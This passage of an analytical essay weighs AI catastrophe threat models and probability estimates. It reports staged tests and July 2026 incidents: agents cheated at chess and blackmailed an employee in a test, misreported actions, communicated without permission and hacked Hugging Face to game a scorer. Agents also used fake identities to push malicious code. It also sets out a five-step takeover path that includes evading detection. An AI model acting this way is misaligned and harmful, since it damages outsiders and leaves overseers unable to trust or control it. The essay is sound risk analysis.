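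The reply weakens RAND's fourth condition. An AI that kept people alive and obedient could have them maintain its power stations, so at first it would not need to manage without human help. Permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, but RAND chose not to study that case.

But Rotterdam is a poor example of how little force a takeover needs. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded their country and had the soldiers to occupy it, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to keep power much longer. Under this reply, an AI would have to control everyone instead of killing them, and Carlsmith left that step vaguest.

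### How specific the links are

The grades below show only how specifically the published accounts describe each link. A specific description can still be wrong.

| Link | People misusing AI | AI takeover | Gradual loss of influence | AI and nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Specific: a capable model and a person with bad intentions | Specific: capable systems with the wrong aims | Specific: AI that is cheaper than human labour | Specific: arsenals, and AI in military systems |
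| Triggering event | Partly specific: accounts seldom name the obstacle that AI removes | Partly specific: a system passes its tests, then seeks power | Partly specific: pressure builds up without a single event | Partly specific: several routes, with effects of unknown size |
| Spread to global scale | Specific: contagion | Vague in Carlsmith's report, specific in *AI 2027* | Partly specific: competition and political influence | Specific: escalation, then soot |
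| Mass harm | Specific: disease | Partly specific: several possible weapons, each with obstacles | Vague: people somehow lose access to necessities | Specific: explosions and famine |
| Failure to recover | Vague | Specific: AI systems stop people from regaining control | Partly specific: votes and strikes no longer work | Vague |

The case for AI takeover is more specific than the case for nuclear war about why humanity would not recover, because survivors of a nuclear war would not face an intelligent opponent trying to stop them from rebuilding. Ng's complaint about vagueness is fair for the intermediate steps in Carlsmith's account of takeover and in the gradual model, but much less fair for those in the other two models.

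### Does a threat need an exact story?

Cristianini's request for a "tangible scenario" is reasonable, because people can check a scenario that has specific steps and work out where to interrupt it. They can do little with a bare warning that AI might kill everyone. RAND's four conditions are useful because they are specific. Evaluators can test whether an AI system is able to deceive people, and governments can keep AI away from missile launches.

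Yet some researchers who take the danger seriously have avoided writing detailed stories. They expect any such story to be wrong, and they worry that a reader who spots one mistake will dismiss the whole concern. If a story has ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. But if there are 20 different stories, each with a 1% chance, and no two can both happen, the chance that one of them happens is 20%. Showing that the scenario in *AI 2027* is improbable therefore does little to show that AI takeover in general is improbable.

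An advocate who uses this defence has to show that the stories do not all depend on the same doubtful step. If every takeover story needs AI systems to run factories without human help, for example, an obstacle to that makes all of them less likely, and adding more stories does not help much.

People do not expect exact stories about the older dangers. No analyst can say which false alarm will start a nuclear war, and the National Academies committee chose four war scenarios without claiming that any of them would happen. Analysts can still say what kind of alarm would be dangerous and which safeguards would have to fail. This standard is fairer than requiring an exact story and stricter than requiring only that a catastrophe be possible. Sienicki and Sienicki apply it to AI by listing the barriers that would have to fail, including testing, containment, government oversight and emergency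 intervention, without predicting an exact sequence of events.

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe often use chess to argue that they don't need to describe the pathway in even this much detail. An amateur who plays Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, can be almost certain of losing without predicting any of his moves. In the same way, they argue, people can expect to lose a conflict with a much more intelligent AI without knowing how they would lose.

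The analogy does show that someone can predict a result without predicting the steps. But the amateur's confidence comes from a record of past games, which chess players summarise as ratings. In the standard formula, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in ratings. For a difference of 800 points this is about 1%. The formula works because players have tested it in a huge number of games. AI takeover has no such record, so the analogy takes for granted the kind of evidence that critics say is missing.

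The chess analogy also assumes that skill almost entirely decides the outcome. Chess players start with equal pieces, and neither can call in help or switch the other off. If Carlsen started without his queen and rooks, many club players would beat him. People currently have a material advantage over AI because they control most of the world's resources, including power stations, factories and armies. That advantage would shrink if they handed control of them to AI, as they do in *AI 2027* and in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Finally, a chess opponent is trying to win by definition, but anyone using the analogy still has to show that an AI system would work against people.

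Comparisons with animals have similar problems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can influence the AI they build.

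More fundamentally, Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, they write, but biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

Being unable to imagine how AI could cause a catastrophe is no reason to assign that outcome a low probability or a high one. People who had never heard of viruses had still seen epidemics kill, even though they couldn't explain how. This is an important difference from AI takeover, for which researchers have proposed explanations but there is no record of harm.

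## What has been observed in AI systems

Nobody has seen an AI system take over anything larger than a cluster of computers, but researchers can already test several early steps in the proposed pathways. They can measure what AI systems can do and how much they help people, and watch for systems that break rules. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations and people without anyone telling them to, which gave investigators better evidence than a staged test. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task over many steps using software tools. One model can run as thousands of agents at once.

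### Hacking ability

The clearest measurements are of hacking ability, which an AI system would probably need to take over and which people could also misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

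In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

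With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence, so the improvement from 3 to 6 successes might be luck. The change from no completed attacks by any model to several within two months is harder to dismiss.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, had no defenders watching, and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview was able to attack a well-defended system.

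AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or roughly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or less than a threefold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

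### Staged tests of unintended behaviour

An AI system that can hack is much less worrying if it only does so when asked. Researchers have tested whether models break rules without being asked by putting them in invented situations where doing so would help them reach a goal. In a well-known example from Anthropic, a model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an employee who might block its goal was having an affair. The model sometimes blackmailed the employee.

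Another group told models to play chess against Stockfish, a program that beats any human. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The researchers also counted some unexpected moves as cheating because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though a simpler explanation is that the model played a bad move.

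That last objection comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), in which twelve researchers at AISI criticise both studies and many others. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could invent phrases. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

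Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of aims that people did not intend, repeats several of these mistakes:

- **Anecdotes.** Journalists and researchers often repeat that GPT-4 lied to a hired worker to get past a test designed to block robots. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and had browsed the web on the model's behalf.
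- **Missing controls.** In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This could simply mean that models follow instructions.
- **Unclear theory.** A model with two conflicting instructions may waver between them. That sounds sinister if one of the instructions is to shut down, but nobody would worry if they were about which dessert to recommend.
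- **Human-like readings.** Words such as "pretending" and "willing" imply beliefs and desires. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown any wish to be one.

Summerfield and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would resort to it in ordinary use. They want stronger evidence because they think the danger may be real.

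### The Hugging Face incident

A year later, an accident produced much stronger evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, but had tried to stop the agents from reaching the internet or each other. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

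These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

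The attack seems to have begun as an attempt to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because in their written reasoning they assumed it would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), explained the attack as a search for answers stored on Hugging Face, but METR found that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers.

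A Hugging Face employee who helped analyse the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the investigators also found behaviour that went well beyond ordinary cheating. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then carried on. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent recorded one action while taking another, though only on a small scale.

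OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training then reinforced the cheating. This fits Carlsmith's argument that developers who reward success may get systems that pursue it in ways nobody intended.

The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

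METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They looked mostly at one week, and their records of it were incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. But the basic facts do not depend on METR, because Hugging Face detected the attack independently and OpenAI had good reason not to exaggerate what its own models had done.

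### AISI's 122 test runs

Later that month AISI had its own incident while running a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
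|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July. It has found no resulting harm.

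The table is a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. It seems to show misbehavior in about one run in five, but most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, and later agents used accounts and material the first had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cannot tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

### Which objections the incidents answer

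The complaint about contrived set-ups applies less to the July incidents, because nobody had designed these tests to tempt agents into attacking outsiders, and the targets were real. But the conditions were still unusual. OpenAI and AISI had both reduced safeguards and set hacking tasks, some of which were impossible or seemed so because of mistakes in the instructions. Breaking into an outsider's computer is a smaller step for an agent already told to break into another one than for an agent booking flights. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

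The objection that the evidence is anecdotal is also weaker now. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and reported how many went wrong, and METR had a large archive of messages to study. However, the 1,200 agents cannot be counted as independent cases, because they were copies of a few models and influenced each other. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them joined in. Many of the rest may never have found the ones that did.

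Neither incident had a control group, so it is hard to say what caused the behaviour. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some of its agents broke rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

The incidents do not show whether human-like descriptions of AI are justified. METR describes agents expressing "great excitement" at finding one another, but a model trained on human writing can produce excited sentences whether or not it feels anything. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack either way.

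An agent's reason for breaking rules matters for predicting what AI systems will do next. An agent that breaks rules only to finish a task has no reason to continue once the task is over, while a takeover would need aims that last much longer. The best evidence of aims beyond finishing a task is that some agents risked their own scores for the group. OpenAI's explanation for this cooperation is fairly mundane. It had trained some models to work in teams, and it believes the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

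### Comparison with nuclear near misses

These incidents are precursors, like the false alarms of the Cold War. Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) makes the most alarming case. Cotra was one of METR's investigators and was giving a personal view. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described how the rest might happen:

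1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They interfere with the systems that are meant to detect them.
3. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company develops them.
4. The company hands over more of its work to AI, until the agents control how it develops future systems.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, and the agents seize power.

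The agents in July made some progress on the first two steps. They communicated without permission for days and altered some of their own records, though they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than the people in charge. Nothing in the published reports resembles the last three steps.

"50% of the way" is therefore hard to interpret. Two steps out of five is 40%, but the later steps may be far harder, and nobody can measure the distance. One reader of Cotra's essay also doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, and suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks.

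In 1983 the missiles were ready to launch, and tests had shown what the warheads would do. One wrong decision could have started a nuclear war. An AI takeover would have needed many more things to go wrong after July 2026, including some that nobody has shown to be possible, so in that respect the nuclear near misses came much closer to catastrophe.

But the AI incidents are less reassuring than the nuclear false alarms in one respect, because AI models change every few months. American nuclear warning systems worked in roughly the same way for years, so each alarm that operators correctly dismissed was some evidence that they would dismiss the next false one. Evidence that people can stop the agents of July 2026 does not show that they can stop more capable ones. Cotra expects that by about early 2027, agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running. She also fears that there may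 be no clear warning next time, because future agents could hide their activity better.

The safeguards that worked in July did so partly by design and partly by luck. Hugging Face had security staff to catch intruders, and the person who rejected the malicious code in AISI's incident was doing a reviewer's job. But AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the agents. It admits that in several cases the safety margin was narrow and depended on people being careful.

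### AI that speeds up AI research

The time available to improve these safeguards depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. Better AI can help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which make the next AI better. In *AI 2027*, this feedback loop is why AI overtakes people so quickly.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measured AI capability with an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines the results of many tests into one score. A simplified version of their calculation follows one extra point on the index around the loop:

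1. The extra point makes AI research more productive by some fraction, x.
2. Algorithms eventually become more efficient by about the same fraction. This estimate comes from past growth, when research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year.
3. The more efficient algorithms raise the index by about 6.5 times x.

The loop sustains itself if one extra point leads to more than one further point. That requires 6.5x > 1, so x has to be above about 15%.

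To estimate the real value of x, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI gave engineers any benefit at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out as:

x = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point

At that rate, each extra point leads to only about 0.56 of a further point, so the gains shrink with each cycle. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

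They call the calculation very rough. The threshold depends heavily on the second step, which assumes how much a given increase in research effort improves algorithms. If the improvement were twice as large as they assume, the threshold would fall to just under 8%, and the estimated 9% would already be above it. If it were half as large, the threshold would be about 31%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the current value is rising.

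In an April 2026 comparison, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, and they may soon use up the easiest improvements. AI could also become very good at raising scores on AI research tests without improving as much at other work.

A self-sustaining loop would make AI more capable in less time, leaving developers less time to find and fix problems like those of July 2026. The loop would not harm anyone by itself.

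### Help for people with bad intentions

The misuse pathway depends on uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers chose versions without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

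For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy, not one that could cause a pandemic. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is very uncertain and does not establish that AI was no help. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

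When the researchers combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, and finished one task about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

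The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not show how much newer models would help. It also did not test the people who might worry a government most, such as a well-funded group with trained scientists, who would face different obstacles from a student working alone. A small benefit could still matter if many people tried to make a weapon, although they would also have to obtain a dangerous pathogen and release it, and the trial did not cover either step.

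The evidence of misuse is more direct for hacking. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports real cases, but describes a significant gap in what is known about which kinds of attacker gain most. Those cases do little to support the pandemic scenario, because the harm from stolen data does not spread from person to person as a disease does.

### What has not been observed

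People regained control after both incidents in July 2026. No AI system has taken lasting control of a company or a government, and none has caused mass casualties. Nobody is known to have used AI to start an epidemic.

The grades below cover the two pathways that these experiments and incidents mainly concern. For misuse, the grades from the third link onward are based on what is known about engineered pandemics.

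| Link | AI takeover | People using AI to start a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Strong that capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, weak for aims that outlast the task | Weak to moderate: mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit at most |
| Triggering event | Strong that agents have attacked real organisations without permission, weak for an attempt to seize lasting control | Weak: no known case |
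| Spread to global scale | Weak: hundreds of agents cooperated, but only for days | Moderate: natural pandemics and probably the influenza of 1977 |
| Mass harm | Weak: no cases | Moderate for tens of millions of deaths, weak for billions |
| Failure to recover | Weak: no cases | Weak |

The evidence is much less relevant to the other two pathways. A gradual loss of human influence would show up in wages, taxes and elections, not in tests of individual models. Hacking tests cannot show how a president would respond to an AI adviser during a nuclear crisis.

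The case for AI takeover is more specific than it is well evidenced. Published accounts explain clearly why people could not recover from a takeover, but in both incidents of July 2026, staff began shutting the agents down on the same day that security monitoring raised an alarm.

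## Calculations of the probability of AI catastrophe

AI agents have attacked real organisations but have never caused a catastrophe, so the probability of one can't be calculated from how often it has happened. The usual method is to estimate the probability of each step in a threat model and multiply the results. Barrett and colleagues did this for accidental nuclear war, and took some of their inputs from records of false alarms. For AI takeover, nearly every input is a subjective probability.

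### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in 2021, when he gave each of his six premises a probability.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that plans and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
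| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Specialised tools may do the work instead |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Training and testing may remove most problems |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier, smaller failures may prompt people to act |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain even very costly failures |
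| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and thought he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The health economist Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find revised figures for the separate steps, so readers cannot tell which of those figures Carlsmith changed.

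The total is very sensitive to the inputs. Subtracting 20 percentage points from the probability of every step gives 0.36%. Adding 20 points to each, up to a maximum of 99%, gives 25%, about 70 times as high. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Barrett and colleagues' results for nuclear war also varied widely, by a factor of about 7,000. They could narrow part of that range by collecting more records, but no such records existed for Carlsmith's estimate.

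He offered the numbers mainly so that people could see where they disagreed with him. He also gave two reasons to distrust the numbers. Most of the people he discussed AI with already worried about it. The whole argument also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such forecasts usually turned out wrong.

### The danger of treating linked steps as separate

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. In the last, which Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reposted, the party would go to great lengths to avoid nominating him. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage:

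(1/2)^6 ≈ 1.6%, or about 2%

Trump won the nomination. One result cannot prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, because an event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. But Silver later wrote that his team had "basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. The calculation should have raised Trump's chances at the later stages, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked.

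Suppose, with invented numbers, that Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate with a 90% chance of surviving each stage or a weak one with a 10% chance. Before the race, his chance of surviving any given stage would be 50%. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, but his chance of surviving all six stages would be about half of 0.9^6, or 27%, which is 17 times as high. If he survived the first stage, the chance that he was strong would rise from 50% to 90%, and his chance of surviving the second from 50% to 82%. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* made the same complaint in practical terms, arguing that forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, but that FiveThirtyEight, Silver's website, had committed itself to the six stages.

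The steps in an AI catastrophe are also linked. If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build than unsafe ones, the same difficulty will probably make failures more common and harder to correct. Carlsmith formally accounted for such links by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but he accepted that people may not fully imagine a world where those steps have happened. They may also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the total.

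The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument as Carlsmith, but separately considers whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Adding that as a seventh step with an 80% chance, and leaving the other six unchanged, would cut Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 4.1% without any change in the actual risk. Carlsmith points out in reply that using fewer steps can hide real obstacles, and that some events do require many things to happen.

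### From single numbers to distributions

Bates objected that Carlsmith had used a single number for each step, even though people disagree greatly about some of them. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He assumed that someone had already invented the relevant kind of AI, so he dropped Carlsmith's first step and added one to exclude AI that people had deliberately told to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave:

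0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 18.7%

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

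The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the product low, however high the other answers are. If four of the six answers are 60% and one is 10%, the product is only about 1.3% even if the sixth is 100%.

Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, but this depends on an unusual way of averaging his results. He converted each result into odds (the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe), took the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of n numbers), and converted that back into a probability.

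Critics replied that this is the wrong average for a bet. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 1% risk and one with a 50% risk. Someone who does not know which world they are in faces a 25.5% risk, because about 255 out of every 1,000 people in that position would meet the catastrophe. Bates's method gives about 9%. One critic calculated that the ordinary average of his simulations was 9.65%, six times his best estimate. (It is below 18.7% because Bates had also averaged the answers to each question through their odds.)

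A geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for combining different people's forecasts of the same event, which is arguably what a survey collects. Bates said he preferred it only weakly and cared more about the spread. He argued that if the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, it is worth spending a lot to find out which, and that a single average hides this uncertainty.

The random mixing can also combine a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the next, even though a person who thinks safe AI is hard to build may also think unsafe AI is hard to contain. Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" when steps are linked in this way. It also measures only what 42 people believed. Their disagreement may be the most useful result. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving system would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for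 the whole group. This step, the one Carlsmith described most vaguely, accounted for nearly all the difference between the two totals.

### Counting the ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity could escape destruction by AI:

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
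- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable the systems that would do so.

AI destroys humanity only if all four of these fail. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the four failures, each conditional on the earlier ones, using the estimates of several imaginary people.

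| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but the two estimates of survival are 34% and 99.99%. They also miscalculate the chance of destruction for a person who gives each escape a chance of between 5% and 25%. They put the lower end of that person's range at about 24%, but it should be 0.75^4, or about 32%.

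They argue that each way of avoiding destruction faces a serious obstacle. Companies are spending heavily on more powerful AI, and a ban would need countries to cooperate while each had a reason to cheat. AI systems might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They conclude that the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Even someone who thought there was an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus would happen would need to think that, if neither did, alignment or oversight had a 75% chance of working, just to get the chance of destruction down to 5%.

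The approach is useful because it requires sceptics to say what they expect to save humanity. But Cappelen and colleagues also want it to shift the burden of proof onto sceptics. That works only if powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something stopped it, and many sceptics deny that. The list may also be incomplete. RAND's team, for example, argued that killing everyone would be physically very difficult. Adding that as a fifth way to survive, with a 50% chance, would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and colleagues allow for other survival stories but leave readers to add them.

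Their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's either, because they cover the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and because they use a different definition of destruction. That definition includes a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a loss of political control alone.

### Steps to doom or steps to safety

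Eli Lifland, a forecaster, argued in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's list of what must go wrong would push people towards low estimates. Lifland thought it more natural to ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised a similar concern.

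The layout matters most to people who know little and put 50% on everything:

- If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, its probability is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%.
- If any one of four escapes is enough, its probability is (1/2)^4, or 6.25%.
- If safety needs six things to go right, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − (1/2)^6, or 98.4%.

The same ignorance produces estimates of both 1.6% and 98.4%, and rewording an estimate does little to fix this. A reader of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* restated the report's 5% estimate as 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which sounds bolder. Carlsmith rewrote his steps in positive terms, such as "There won't be strong incentives", and got the same answer. But he had deliberately kept the versions consistent, so this was not much of an independent check.

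Carlsmith's layout fits better if there is only one dangerous system, since one successful barrier might stop it. If developers keep building new systems, the barriers have to hold each time, which favours Lifland's layout. Bates noted that his model assumed only one such system. With 20 systems that each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The real risks would not be independent, since a safeguard that stopped one system might well stop the next, but a later system could still cause a catastrophe after the first was stopped.

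### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen wanted something more rigorous than guesses. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an actual mathematical model* quotes a 2023 conversation in which he says he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model of this process". He said researchers had published many models of COVID-19 and climate change, but he could find none of how AI would end the world. He wanted people worried about AI to publish their models so that others could examine the assumptions, instead of writing long essays online.

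Some people replied that models of parts of the process already existed. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when developers could afford to train very powerful AI, and Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI might then improve. But both models concern Carlsmith's first step, and neither describes how AI could kill people.

Others said Cowen was asking for the wrong tool. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion, but nobody has an equation that predicts whether a government will build a bomb. Similarly, climate researchers can simulate warming much better than they can predict how governments will treat the people it displaces.

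A third reply, from the LessWrong discussion of Cowen's challenge, gave an example of an event with no trend leading up to it. Someone looking at the apes of the distant past, and trying to predict that their descendants would kill ground sloths, large animals on another continent, would have had no rising count of dead sloths to extrapolate. The forecaster would have had to tell a speculative story in which the apes' descendants invented weapons.

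The sloth example explains why a real danger might not appear in any data, but it doesn't help distinguish a true warning from the many false ones a forecaster could have given. Cowen's comparison with climate science is fair on this point, because climate researchers can check their models against temperatures measured in past decades. Carlsmith's multiplication of six subjective probabilities is also a mathematical model, and he published his assumptions, but it can't be checked in this way because there have been no AI takeovers.

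### What an informative model would need

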